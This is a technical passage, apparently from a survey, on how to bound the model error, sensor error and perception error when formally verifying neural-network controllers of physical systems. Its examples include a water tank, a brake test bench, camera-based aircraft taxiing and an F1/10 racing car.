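The model error bound $m$ limits how far an inspectable network can differ from a physical plant that nobody can describe exactly. Engineers can obtain it in three main ways. If they trust a set of equations for the plant, they can prove by computation that the network stays close to those equations. If they have recordings of the plant, they can add uncertainty to the model until its reachable sets contain every recorded run. They can also keep some runs out of training, measure the network's error on them, and derive a bound that holds with a stated probability.

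### Certified closeness to known equations

An engineer who already has equations may still want a surrogate, because a piecewise-linear network can be easier to analyse than a formula full of sines and square roots. The error bound $\epsilon$ that Mathiesen and colleagues treat as a disturbance must then hold between the network $N$ and the dynamics $f$ at every point of the region and in every component. Testing at sample points cannot establish this, because the error may be larger between them. Their method covers the whole region with boxes:

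1. In a box with centre $c$, it replaces $f$ by its tangent at $c$ plus an interval for the curvature that the tangent misses. If the matrix of second derivatives has norm at most $M$ in the box, this remainder is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} M \lVert x - c \rVert^2$.
2. A network verifier searches the box for a point where, given these bounds on $f$, the error could exceed $\epsilon$. The bounds are linear in $x$, so the search involves only linear functions and the piecewise-linear network.
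3. If no such point exists, the box counts as certified. If the search finds one, the method evaluates $f$ itself there. Either the error really exceeds $\epsilon$ and the network has failed, or the tangent was too crude, in which case the method halves the box and tries again.

The method treats each output separately and splits a box only along the axes that matter for that output, so an output that is linear in the state may need only one box. On ten benchmark systems with up to seven variables, Mathiesen and colleagues certified networks with three layers of 64 units in at most 95 seconds each. dReal, the solver that earlier work relied on, exceeded its one-hour limit on eight of the ten.

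One of these benchmarks, a water tank, is simple enough to follow the error through by hand. The level $x$ changes at the rate $\dot{x} = 1.5 - \sqrt{x}$, with a constant inflow and an outflow that grows with the pressure. For levels between 0.1 and 10, the certified error of the larger network is 0.007. The level in the equation therefore also obeys

$$\dot{x} = N(x) + d, \qquad |d| \le 0.007.$$

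Here one can bound the effect of the disturbance $d$ without a verifier. Under the equation, a higher level drains faster, so over this range the gap between two runs shrinks at a rate of at least $1/(2\sqrt{10}) = 0.158$ times its size. The disturbance widens the gap at a rate of at most 0.007, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds $0.007/0.158 = 0.044$. For a smaller network with a certified error of 0.097, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.61. Neither run can leave the range, because under both the equation and the network the level rises at the bottom of the range and falls at the top.

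Suppose the pump on the real tank delivers 1.55 instead of 1.5. The equation is then wrong by 0.05, seven times the certified error, and the real tank settles at a level of 2.40 rather than the predicted 2.25. The surrogate can differ from the real tank's rate of change by up to 0.057, and the bound on the gap rises from 0.044 to 0.36. The certification could not have revealed this error because it compares the surrogate only with the equation. The model error bound for the plant is the sum of the certified error and the equation's error. Computation can make the certified error arbitrarily small, but establishing the equation's error requires measurements on the tank.

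Certification is still useful, because a network with a low average error can have large errors at some states. In another experiment, a network predicted the next 50 states of a small quadratic system all at once. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. But the search found two starting states, both near a corner of the region, from which several predictions missed by more than the tolerance of 0.1. Mathiesen and colleagues suggest that training data often underrepresent such corners. The method certified the other boxes, which made up 99.03 per cent of the region, and an engineer could use their union as the domain of validity and keep the system out of the rest. The 99.03 per cent is a share of volume, not a probability, so a machine that always starts in the uncertified corner would never start in the certified part.

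The reference can also be a network. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units on runs of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic example, and then certified a network about one sixtieth of its size against it. The certification took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes, with a tolerance of 0.6 on a region 60 units wide in each direction. It bounds only the difference between the two networks, so the larger network's error must be added to bound the smaller network's error relative to the Lorenz equations.

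In principle, the method doesn't need equations, only linear bounds on $f$ in each box, which can be computed from the value of $f$ at the centre and a Lipschitz constant. An engineer could therefore measure the real plant on a grid, but the number of measurements grows exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose the Lipschitz constant is 1, each variable ranges from $-1$ to 1, and the bounds should be within 0.05 of the measured value. That takes 20 boxes along each axis, or 400 measurements for two variables and 1.28 billion for seven. The Lipschitz constant also becomes a premise about the physical plant. If a wheel starts to slip at some speed between two grid points, the bounds can be wrong even if every measurement is accurate.

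### Enlarging the model until it contains the data

Where nobody trusts the equations, the evidence has to come from the plant. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, look for a model that predicts a set of possible outputs at each step, large enough to contain whatever the plant does. They call a starting state together with a sequence of inputs a test case. A model is reachset-conformant if, for every possible test case $j$ and every time step $k$,

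$$\mathcal{Y}_k^{(j)}(\text{plant}) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k^{(j)}(\text{model}),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_k^{(j)}$ is the set of outputs that can occur at step $k$.

Containment suffices for safety because if the model's set does not intersect the unsafe region, neither does any subset of it, including the plant's set. Containment is also necessary if every safety property is to carry over. Suppose the plant can produce an output $y$ at some step and the model cannot. If the only unsafe outcome is $y$ at that step, the plant can violate a safety property that the model satisfies. A particular safety property may still carry over without containment, because the output that the model misses may be harmless.

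Reachset conformance compares the model and the plant separately at each step, which is enough for "never hits the wall" but not for properties that link different times. Suppose every run of a pendulum model swings to an angle $a$ or $-a$ and stays there, while the real pendulum can also swing from one to the other. The reachable sets are the same at every step, so the model is reachset-conformant, but its property "never changes sides" is false of the pendulum. Transferring such properties requires trace conformance, which means the model can reproduce each whole sequence of the plant's outputs. Simulation conformance also requires the model to reproduce the states.

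To find a reachset-conformant model, one adds uncertain terms to a nominal model, for example to its friction, input and sensor reading. A linear program then finds the widths of these terms that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every recorded output. The nominal model can be a physical formula or a neural network.

The condition covers only recorded outputs. No finite number of measurements inside the model's sets can prove conformance, because the next run may behave differently, although a single measurement outside its set refutes it. Lützow and Althoff make the same point about their own method. If the measurements are noisy, conformance also applies to the sensor readings rather than the plant's true position, so the claim still needs a premise about the sensors.

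The choice of verifier also matters, because switching to a tighter one can invalidate a safety argument unless someone repeats the conformance check with the new tool. For the cart that starts 4 to 5 metres from a wall, a crude verifier gave a distance of 2.05 to 3.71 metres after two seconds, and a careful one gave 2.47 to 3.29 metres. Suppose the real cart was once recorded at 2.3 metres at that moment. An engineer who checks conformance with the crude sets finds the recording inside them and accepts the model. A colleague who then verifies with the careful sets can prove that the surrogate stays at least 2.4 metres from the wall, although the real cart has been closer. Both computations are sound for the surrogate, but the crude sets contained the recording only because they were loose. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the verification algorithm to be either the one used for identification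 or one that over-approximates more.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, remove this dependence on the algorithm. They require the recorded outputs to lie in the reachable sets of a linearised model, which one can compute exactly. They then add enough uncertainty to the nonlinear model that its true reachable sets contain the linearised ones. Any sound verifier computes a set that contains the true one, so that set also contains the recorded outputs.

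### How many runs are enough?

Although recordings cannot prove conformance, they can support a statistical version of it. Suppose the linear program chooses $q$ widths from $n$ recorded runs, and the recorded runs and a new run are independent draws from the same distribution. Then the expected probability that the model's sets contain the whole new run is at least

$$1 - \frac{q}{n+1}.$$

This follows from symmetry. If we solve the program for all $n+1$ runs, including the new one, at most $q$ of them determine the solution, and deleting any other run would leave it unchanged. If the new run falls outside the sets computed from the first $n$, adding it changes the solution, so it must be one of those $q$. Each run is equally likely to be among them, so this happens with probability at most $q/(n+1)$.

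This is an average over possible data sets, so a particular data set may give a worse result. A second bound covers this case. For a pendulum model with five widths and 500 recorded runs, it gives confidence above 0.999999 that at least 95 per cent of new runs conform. Raising that share to 98 per cent at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. Lützow and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated pendulum that was 5 per cent longer than the model assumed. Because the widths compensated for the wrong length, coverage fell below the level guaranteed with 99 per cent confidence in only five of 2,400 repetitions, where 24 would have been acceptable.

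They also work with measurements from an industrial robot arm, a KUKA KR300. The nominal model consists of the rigid-body equations plus friction terms, which they fitted on two reserved trajectories. Giving every torque, disturbance and sensor its own width would take at least 24. For reachset conformance, they left out the uncertainty in the six torques, tied the twelve disturbances to a single width and kept a separate width for the reading at each of the six joints, seven in total. By the formula above, an expected coverage of 95 per cent then requires 139 runs instead of 479. But this reduction relies on modelling choices, namely fixing the proportions between the twelve disturbances, omitting torque uncertainty and treating the measured starting states as accurate.

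The "runs" in this experiment are windows of five 0.1-second steps, taken from random points in 34 recorded trajectories after low-pass filtering. The guarantee therefore covers only the filtered joint angles over half a second of motion in those 34 trajectories. Thousands of windows drawn at random from them would be independent samples of the recorded motions, but would provide no information about a new motion with a heavier load. A guarantee about new motions would require drawing whole motions at random from those the robot will perform and counting each as one run.

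### A neural surrogate on a brake test bench

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies reachset conformance to a car's brake on a test bench. A hydraulic unit tracks a commanded pressure, and a caliper presses the pads against the disk. The recordings are eight braking runs from 100 km/h, each 1.5 seconds long, at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces.

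They treat the hydraulic unit as a black box and train a network with 16 hidden units to predict the next pressure from the last ten pressures and the last ten commands. They then add 18 uncertain terms, one to each bias in the network and one to the pressure reading, and use the linear program to set their widths. Sixteen of the widths come out as zero. The remaining two terms, on the bias of one hidden unit and on the pressure reading, are enough for the reachable sets to contain all eight recordings.

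For new runs, however, the coverage formula gives $1 - 18/9 = -1$, which provides no information. An expected coverage of 95 per cent would take 359 runs. The formula also assumes that the nominal model was obtained without the runs used here, but the network was trained on the same eight. A second model, with a physical formula for the pressure and six uncertain terms, did contain two runs that had not been used to identify it. That is encouraging, but with six runs for six widths the formula guarantees only 14 per cent. Lützow and colleagues write that the eight runs demonstrate the workflow and that useful guarantees would need considerably more runs, with varied inputs.

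The recorded conditions also limit the model's domain of validity. All eight runs used the same constant reference pressure of 54 bar. The surfaces and temperatures vary, so the data provide some evidence about a wet disk, but none about a gentle stop at 20 bar or a driver who pumps the pedal. A table of the recorded conditions is often the most accurate description of the domain an engineer can give, and here it would list only one pressure.

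A small change can take a system outside its model. After the engineers doubled the pressure controller's gain, the pressure in a ninth braking run rose faster between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds than the old physical model's sets allowed. They enlarged the widths until the sets contained the new run, in one case from 0.27 to 0.73. The updated model fits the ninth run by construction, so testing it would require another run.

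The main theorem of the brake paper is that if each component's model is reachset-conformant, so is the model of the components connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. The hydraulic unit's output is the caliper's input, so if the hydraulic model's set contains the true output, the caliper model's set contains the true torque. In a loop, the same argument applies one time step at a time, provided that the feedback arrives at least one step later. A manufacturer can therefore test parts on separate benches before the whole machine exists. The statistical guarantee also carries over, with the widths of all components added in the formula, but only if each part's bench tests resemble what the part will experience inside the assembled machine.

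### Conformal inference on held-out trajectories

Conformal inference puts a margin around the model's predictions instead of searching for widths inside the model. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use it where the system is available only as a simulator. They train a neural surrogate to predict the next $K$ states from a starting state and compute the surrogate's reachable sets for all starting states. They then inflate these sets by an error bound taken from a fresh batch of trajectories.

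The bound is a quantile. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out trajectories and the permitted risk is 5 per cent. For each trajectory, compute a single score for the surrogate's error, and sort the scores. If the new trajectory comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible places among them. It is therefore at most the $\ell$-th smallest score with probability at least $\ell/1001$, and the smallest $\ell$ that makes this at least 0.95 is

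$$\ell = \lceil 1001 \times 0.95 \rceil = \lceil 950.95 \rceil = 951.$$

The 951st smallest score becomes the margin. This requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the accuracy of the surrogate, though an inaccurate surrogate produces a large margin.

As with reachset conformance, the 95 per cent coverage is an average over possible batches. With 1,000 trajectories, the coverage of a particular margin will usually lie within about 1.4 percentage points of 95. The two methods are closely related. If the linear program sets only one width, its coverage formula gives $n/(n+1)$, which is also the coverage from taking the largest of $n$ conformal scores.

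The definition of the score strongly affects how much data the method needs. An earlier version computed a separate margin for each state variable at each time step and combined them with the union bound. With 12 variables and 100 steps there are 1,200 margins, so each may fail with probability at most $0.05/1200$, and the method needs at least 23,999 trajectories to give finite margins. Hashemi and colleagues instead use the largest weighted error over all variables and steps as the score. One margin then covers the whole trajectory, and 19 trajectories are enough to make it finite, although with so few the margin is just the largest error seen. They also train the surrogate to reduce a high quantile of the error, because training for a low average error can leave a few very large errors that enlarge the sets.

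This kind of score already includes the error that accumulates over the whole run, so we don't need to propagate a one-step error through a recursion. If the simulated loop has noisy sensors and imperfect motors, the score also includes their effects.

### When the real runs follow another distribution

The quantile argument requires the new trajectory to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. This condition fails if the held-out trajectories came from a simulator and the new one comes from a machine. Hashemi and colleagues instead assume that the two distributions differ by at most a stated amount. One way to measure the difference is total variation, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. If it is at most $\tau$, an event with probability 0.97 in the simulator has probability at least $0.97 - \tau$ on the machine.

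With a shift of 0.02 and a permitted risk of 5 per cent, the margin must therefore cover 97 per cent of simulated trajectories. The rank becomes $\lceil 1001 \times 0.97 \rceil = 971$. Larger shifts push it further into the tail:

| Total-variation shift | Coverage needed in the simulator | Score to use, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 951st smallest |
| 0.02 | 97% | 971st smallest |
| 0.04 | 99% | 991st smallest |
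| 0.049 | 99.9% | largest |
| 0.05 | 100% | none |

At a shift of 0.05, the margin must be one that no simulated trajectory ever exceeds, which no finite sample can establish. At larger shifts, more data would not help. A shift of 0.06, for example, permits 6 per cent of real runs to behave in ways that never occur in the simulator, with errors of any size, so no finite margin can keep the risk at 5 per cent.

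The user supplies $\tau$ and the method does not check it, so it is a separate premise. It is also awkward to estimate. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and a slight difference in friction shifts the whole distribution upwards. A shift of one twentieth of a standard deviation gives a total variation of 0.02, and a shift of one eighth uses up the entire 5 per cent, yet such a shift would barely change the true 95 per cent quantile. Total variation measures how much probability has moved but not how far, so a harmless offset of a millimetre can raise it as much as a crash does.

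An engineer with access to the machine can avoid part of the problem by calibrating on real trajectories, even if the surrogate learned from simulated ones. The margin then includes the gap between the simulator and the machine on the test days. The engineer would need a shift radius only for later changes, such as wear, a new payload or a different floor. Real runs are expensive, but a hundred of them may be better evidence than a thousand simulated runs and a guess at $\tau$.

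### A surrogate that learned from another controller

The three kinds of bound make different statements, so an engineer cannot simply swap one for another in a proof.

| | Certified closeness | Reachset conformance | Conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the surrogate with | equations | recorded outputs | held-out trajectories |
| Kind of claim | every state in a region | every recorded run, and new runs with some probability | new runs with some probability |
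| Unit | one step, or the rate of change | the set at each step of a run | a whole run |
| After a change of controller | still valid within the region | statistical claim lapses | claim lapses |

A probability per run is weaker than a worst-case bound. The physical guarantee must hold from every state in $X_0$, whereas a conformal margin holds for a starting state drawn at random. All the failures may come from a small part of $X_0$, like the two bad starting states that Mathiesen and colleagues found, and a machine that always starts there would fail every time. The length of a run matters too. If the 95 per cent refers to half-second windows, as it would for the robot arm, a ten-second motion contains 20 of them, and the union bound on the chance of a failure reaches 100 per cent.

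The last row of the table causes the most trouble in practice, because engineers often verify a new controller with a surrogate trained on data from an old one. A certified bound still holds under the new controller as long as its region covers the commands as well as the state. The spacecraft benchmark includes thrust and thrust angle among its seven variables, so its bound holds for any controller that keeps state and thrust within the stated ranges. Exact reachset conformance would also still hold, since it covers every input sequence. But recordings support only the statistical version, which covers input sequences like the recorded ones. A conformal surrogate that maps a starting state to a whole closed-loop run has the old controller built into it.

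For example, suppose the cart that holds its position at a mark, with a wall 0.15 metres beyond it, obeys $z_{k+1} = z_k + 0.1\,u_k$ exactly. All the data come from runs with the controller $u = -0.5z$, so the next position in the log is always $0.95z$. A surrogate that ignores the command and always predicts $0.95z$ fits this log perfectly. It has zero error on held-out runs, its conformal margin is zero, and it contains every recording without any added uncertainty. Every controller can also be proved safe on this surrogate, because its cart moves slowly towards the mark whatever the command. But with the controller $u = -25z$, the real cart, starting 0.1 metres from the mark on the side away from the wall, moves to $0.1 - 0.25 = -0.15$ metres in a single step and reaches the wall.

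More data of the same kind would not help, because under a fixed controller the command is a function of the state, and their effects cannot be separated using the log. The remedy is to vary the commands deliberately during data collection. But as Lützow and colleagues point out in their work on uncertainty sets, test cases designed to excite the system give a bound that applies to the designed distribution, not the one in operation. A sensible solution is to collect two data sets. One has widely varied commands and is used to train the surrogate. The other comes from runs under the final controller, in the conditions of use, and is used only to calibrate the bound. The calibration set has to be recorded again each time someone retunes the controller, so the first runs under the new controller have to take place without such a bound.

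## What if the controller does not see the true state?

On the physical machine, the controller receives sensor readings, or an estimate that software computes from them, instead of the plant's true state. It therefore needs separate treatment even with a good bound on the model error.

Most proofs assume that the controller sees the true state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the sensor as a function $h(x, \xi)$ of the state $x$ and of outside conditions $\xi$ such as lighting. According to the paper, the verification literature has concentrated on the special case $h(x, \xi) = x$, where the sensor returns the exact state whatever the conditions. The verification cycle relies on this assumption when the verifier bounds the controller's output over the set $X_i$, which contains the surrogate's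 possible states. The bound covers the command only if the controller's input is one of those states.

If the state estimate can be wrong by up to $s$ in each direction, the verifier can bound the controller's output over $X_i$ widened by $s$ in every direction, then propagate the original $X_i$ under every command within those bounds. It must do this at every sampling instant, because sensor errors recur. If it encloses the controller between two parallel linear functions of slope $W$, these must hold over the widened set, and the upper one then moves up and the lower one down by $|W|s$. The resulting sets cover every run in which the estimate stays within $s$ of the true state, with the errors in any order. Whether a fixed $s$ exists depends on the kind of error.

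### Which errors fit under a fixed bound?

Suppose a robot measures its distance to a wall ten times a second by timing reflected laser light (LiDAR). The sensor's range is 5 metres, and the robot moves at up to 2.4 metres per second.

| Error | Example | Bound needed | Further premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded noise | each reading jumps by up to 2 cm | 0.02 m | none |
| Bias | readings are also always 3 cm too long | 0.05 m | the bias does not drift |
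| Delay | each reading is 0.1 s old | 0.24 m | limits on speed and delay |
| Dropped readings | the controller reuses the last reading up to three times | 0.72 m | limits on speed and on losses in a row |
| Fault | a beam bounces off a shiny surface and never returns | 5 m | none, but the bound is useless |

A worst-case proof covers the case where all the errors have the same sign, so it covers a constant bias if the engineer included that bias in $s$. But engineers often estimate noise from the scatter of repeated readings, which a constant bias does not affect. In this example, an engineer who relied on the scatter would set a bound of 0.02 metres when the correct one is 0.05.

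When readings are delayed or dropped, the error is the distance the robot has moved since the measurement. A fixed bound can cover this error only up to a stated speed. At 18 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds gives an error of 1.8 metres.

A fault can make the sensor's reading unrelated to the true distance, so the only safe bound on the error is the sensor's full range. With an error of 5 metres, the controller could receive any input, so the verifier must allow for every command the controller can give. A proof would then have to show that the robot is safe however it steers, which is rarely true. To deal with faults, the safety argument therefore needs a description of which readings can fail and how, a second sensor, or an explicit premise that faults do not occur.

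### Why a constant bound needs its own argument

Many machines filter their readings through an estimator, also called an observer, which predicts the next state with a model and corrects the prediction with the next reading. Each estimate builds on the previous one, so the estimator's error depends on what happened earlier in the run.

Take a robot on a line with position $x_k$, which moves by $0.1u_k$ per step plus a model error $w_k$ of at most $m$. Its sensor gives $y_k = x_k + n_k$, with a reading error $n_k$ of at most $\nu$. If $\hat{x}_k$ now denotes the estimate, a simple observer computes

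$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = \hat{x}_k + 0.1\,u_k + K\,(y_k - \hat{x}_k),$$

where the gain $K$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a reading corrects the prediction. Subtracting the true position gives the error $e_k = \hat{x}_k - x_k$:

$$e_{k+1} = (1-K)\,e_k + K n_k - w_k.$$

Each step multiplies the old error by $1-K$ and adds new error. The long-run bound on the error is $\nu + m/K$, which is 0.03 metres when $\nu = 0.02$ metres, $m = 0.002$ metres and $K = 0.2$.

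This is larger than the error of a single reading. Engineers filter because independent random errors partly cancel. With $K = 0.2$, the standard deviation of the part due to noise drops to a third. A worst-case bound does not reflect this cancellation because it allows all the errors to point the same way.

The figure of 0.03 metres also holds only after the observer has settled. If the robot's initial estimate is wrong by 0.5 metres, the bound takes 18 steps to fall below 0.04. A proof that uses $s = 0.03$ from the first step therefore covers only a robot whose initial estimate is within 0.03 metres of its true position.

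The term $m/K$ makes the sensing premise depend on the premise about model error. If the wheels slip in one part of the room and $m$ rises there to 0.01 metres, the long-run bound becomes 0.07 metres, although the sensor is unchanged. *Neural-ESO* (2026) shows the same dependence in an observer that uses a neural network as part of its plant model. The dynamics that the network fails to capture drive the estimation error. The analysis can show only that this error stays bounded, though it would shrink to zero if the network were perfect.

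Sensor readings are also better in some places than in others. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore assumes an error bound only in a small region, such as one where a camera can recognise many visual features, and relies on a backup controller that can keep the system there. A bound that holds only in one region needs the same induction as the model error bound.

One can also avoid a constant $s$ by adding the estimation error to the state. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) does this, for instance, for a pendulum whose sensor measures only the angle. The observer is a neural network, and the verifier analyses it together with the controller and the plant equations. Adding the error doubles the number of coordinates, and the proof still requires premises about the initial estimation error and about how the readings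 depend on the true state.

### Certified bounds for a learned observer

For observers that contain neural networks, Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, derive an error bound that a network verifier can compute. A KKL observer (named after Kazantzis, Kravaris and Luenberger) translates the plant's state $x$ into new coordinates $z = T(x)$ in which the motion is linear and stable, apart from a term that depends on the reading. The observer runs

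$$\dot{\hat{z}} = A\hat{z} + By$$

from any starting value and translates the result back into a state estimate. With the exact translation, the difference between $\hat{z}$ and $T(x)$ fades to zero. Finding $T$ means solving a partial differential equation, which is rarely possible by hand, so one network $\hat{T}$ learns the translation and another, $\hat{T}^*$, learns the way back.

The error in the new coordinates, $e = \hat{z} - \hat{T}(x)$, then obeys

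$$\dot{e} = Ae - q(x),$$

where the residual $q(x)$ is the amount by which $\hat{T}$ fails to satisfy its equation at $x$. The verifier bounds three quantities over a region:

- $\bar{q}$, the largest residual
- $L$, the Lipschitz constant of $\hat{T}^*$, which limits how much the way back can magnify an error
- $E$, the largest error from translating a state there and back

For the diagonal matrices $A$ in the experiments, with slowest decay rate $\lambda$, the estimation error ends up no larger than

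$$\frac{L\,\bar{q}}{\lambda} + E.$$

Berin-Costain and colleagues certified the quantities for two standard oscillators with two state variables each, of which the sensor measures one.

| | Reverse Duffing | Van der Pol |
|---|---|---|
| Largest residual $\bar{q}$ | 0.000513 | 0.0077 |
| Lipschitz constant $L$ | 235.7 | 23 |
| There-and-back error $E$ | 0.0598 | 0.023 |
| Slowest decay rate $\lambda$ | 1 | 2 |
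| Bound on the estimation error | 0.181 | 0.112 |

The errors in representative simulated runs settled below these bounds. In the Duffing column, the residual is tiny, but the map back to the state can magnify it more than 200 times, so a small training loss is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

Measurement noise of about 1 per cent of the peak output raises the bound for the Van der Pol oscillator from 0.112 to 0.685. The oscillator's measured coordinate stays roughly between $-2$ and 2. The calculation uses a noise limit of 0.033, which is the largest value in the simulated noise, so anyone applying the bound to a real sensor would have to justify a limit separately.

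These results cannot yet be used in a closed-loop proof. The systems have no control input, and Berin-Costain and colleagues leave controlled systems to future work. The reported bounds apply only once the observer has converged, although the derivation also gives a formula for the period before that. A smaller technical gap is that they define $L$ over the translated states, which form a two-dimensional surface in a five-dimensional space. An observer's estimate with any error will generally lie slightly off that surface, so the constant must also hold in a neighbourhood of it.

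The residual also depends on the plant's equations, which the method takes as exact. If the plant's actual rate of change differs by $w$ from the rate the equations give, the error equation gains the term $-\hat{T}'(x)\,w$, where $\hat{T}'$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\hat{T}$. If a surrogate replaced the equations, the certificate would have to include the bound on the model error multiplied by a bound on these derivatives.

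### A second surrogate for the camera

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, and for a realistic scene there is no usable equation for computing them from the state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to stand in for the camera. Their controller keeps a Cessna on the runway as it taxis at 5 metres per second. The controller receives an image from a wing camera, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. It estimates the plane's sideways position and heading error from the image and steers in proportion to both.

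1. They took 10,000 images at known states from the flight simulator X-Plane 11.
2. They trained a generator network to produce an image from a state and two further numbers, called latent variables, against a second network that learned to tell generated images from recorded ones. The latent variables account for differences between images at the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
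3. They trained a smaller network to imitate this generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original.
4. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes four numbers and returns a steering angle, so methods for state-based controllers apply.
5. They divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering in each over all values of the latent variables, and computed which cells the aircraft can reach from which.

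The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds.

The generator is a second surrogate, and it requires a second premise. Let $P(x, \xi)$ be the real image at state $x$ under conditions $\xi$, $G(x, z)$ the generated image with latent variables $z$ from a set $Z$, and $C$ the controller. For every state the plant visits and all conditions of use,

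$$C(P(x, \xi)) \in \{\,C(G(x, z)) : z \in Z\,\}.$$

This requires only that the controller respond to the real image as it would to some generated one. The stronger condition, that the generator can produce the real image itself, practically never holds. At a fixed state, the images generated by varying the two latent variables form at most a two-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional pixel space, and a real image will almost always lie off that surface.

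Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image is from the nearest image that the generator can produce at that state. This measure is useful for comparing generators, but it is limited evidence for the premise because it covers only training images and the proof makes no allowance for the distance. If we knew that every real image lay within some distance of a generated one, the verifier could widen the set of images by that distance. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated images with pixel noise to future work.

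They also reduced the range of the latent variables from $\pm 1$ to $\pm 0.8$, because the generator produced odd images near the edges. A smaller set of images makes the proof easier but the premise harder to satisfy. The generator became only slightly worse by their distance measure. The domain of validity would be narrow even with the full range, because all the images show the same 200 metres of one simulated runway.

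### What should the latent variables stand for?

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), however, argue in the later paper *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that latent variables without physical meaning harm verification, because the verifier must allow a wide range for them and so covers many images that the camera would never take. Their surrogate has no latent variables and produces exactly one image per state. They train it so that the controller reacts to the generated image as it does to the real one, with extra weight on the pixels that influence the command. On four simulated benchmarks, the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with an older kind of generator.

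This requires a stronger premise, that the state alone determines everything in the real image that the controller reacts to. If the controller reacts to brightness, a cloud in front of the sun makes the premise false.

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but tie each one to a physical quantity, such as a lighting condition, with a stated range. This makes the premise easier to check, because an operator can tell whether the light is within its range but cannot check the value of an arbitrary latent variable. Their main test is a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle, with the initial distances and speeds divided into 10,000 cells. Using an existing grey-scale generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. Using their own colour model, they proved 4,677 cells safe,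 found unsafe runs in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which they had not yet analysed.

They trained the surrogate on simulated images and state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces. The controller still receives the car's true speed and uses the camera only for the distance. This is common because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving.

An engineer may also choose a network that gives the controller worse information because it is easier to verify. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues verified a small network that misjudges the distance by 0.384 metres on average. The larger network released with the benchmark is off by only 0.166 metres, but in ten hours on a graphics processor they could verify 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the small one.

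Simple scenes do not need a learned generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) derives bounds on each pixel from the geometry of the objects in the scene, for simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Its premise is that the scene contains only those objects. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses a learned generator and covers all its latent variables, but only samples the starting states, so its guarantee is probabilistic over starting states and worst-case over the images the generator can produce.

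### Bounding the perception error directly

If a perception network turns the image into an estimate of a few state variables, the verifier doesn't need to model the images. It can treat the network's output as the true value plus an error, and needs only a bound on that error. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, obtain the bound by conformal inference from recorded runs. A single bound for all states would be loose, because the error may be small in most places and large in a few. They therefore divide the states into regions, take each run's largest error in a region as its score, and compute one bound per region. They split the permitted risk among the regions, so by the union bound all the bounds hold together with the stated probability. Waite, Geng and colleagues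 (2025) presented an early version of the idea in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*.

The test was Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must gather momentum to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from deliberately blurred images over runs of 90 steps. With seven regions and a total risk of 5 per cent, the widths of the reachable sets totalled 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of a method whose bounds depend on time. On new runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2 per cent of the time.

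Using more regions requires more data and computing. If seven regions share the risk equally, each bound may fail in at most 0.7 per cent of runs, so a finite bound for a region requires at least 139 runs through it. A reachable set that crosses a border between regions must also be split, which raised the verification time from 48 hours to 256. With only two regions, the reachable sets were much wider than those of the time-based method.

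As with other conformal bounds, the 95 per cent figure applies only to runs like the recorded ones, so it covers blur but not a dirty lens. The method also assumes that the plant's equations are known. If a surrogate is used instead, the safety claim must also include the risk that the model error bound fails.

### The F1/10 racing car

The consequences of a false sensing premise are easiest to see when a verified controller runs on hardware. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) ran one on an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives at constant throttle, at up to about 2.4 metres per second, through a corridor with right-angled turns. A neural network receives LiDAR distances ten times a second and steers by up to 15 degrees to either side.

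The plant model consists of standard equations for a car with front steering, fitted to the vehicle. In the geometric sensor model, each beam returns the distance to the wall it points at, up to 5 metres. The full scan has 1,081 beams, far too many for the verifier, so the controllers tested on hardware use 21. Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve of these controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. They set out to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the corridor, stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, which takes it through the first turn.

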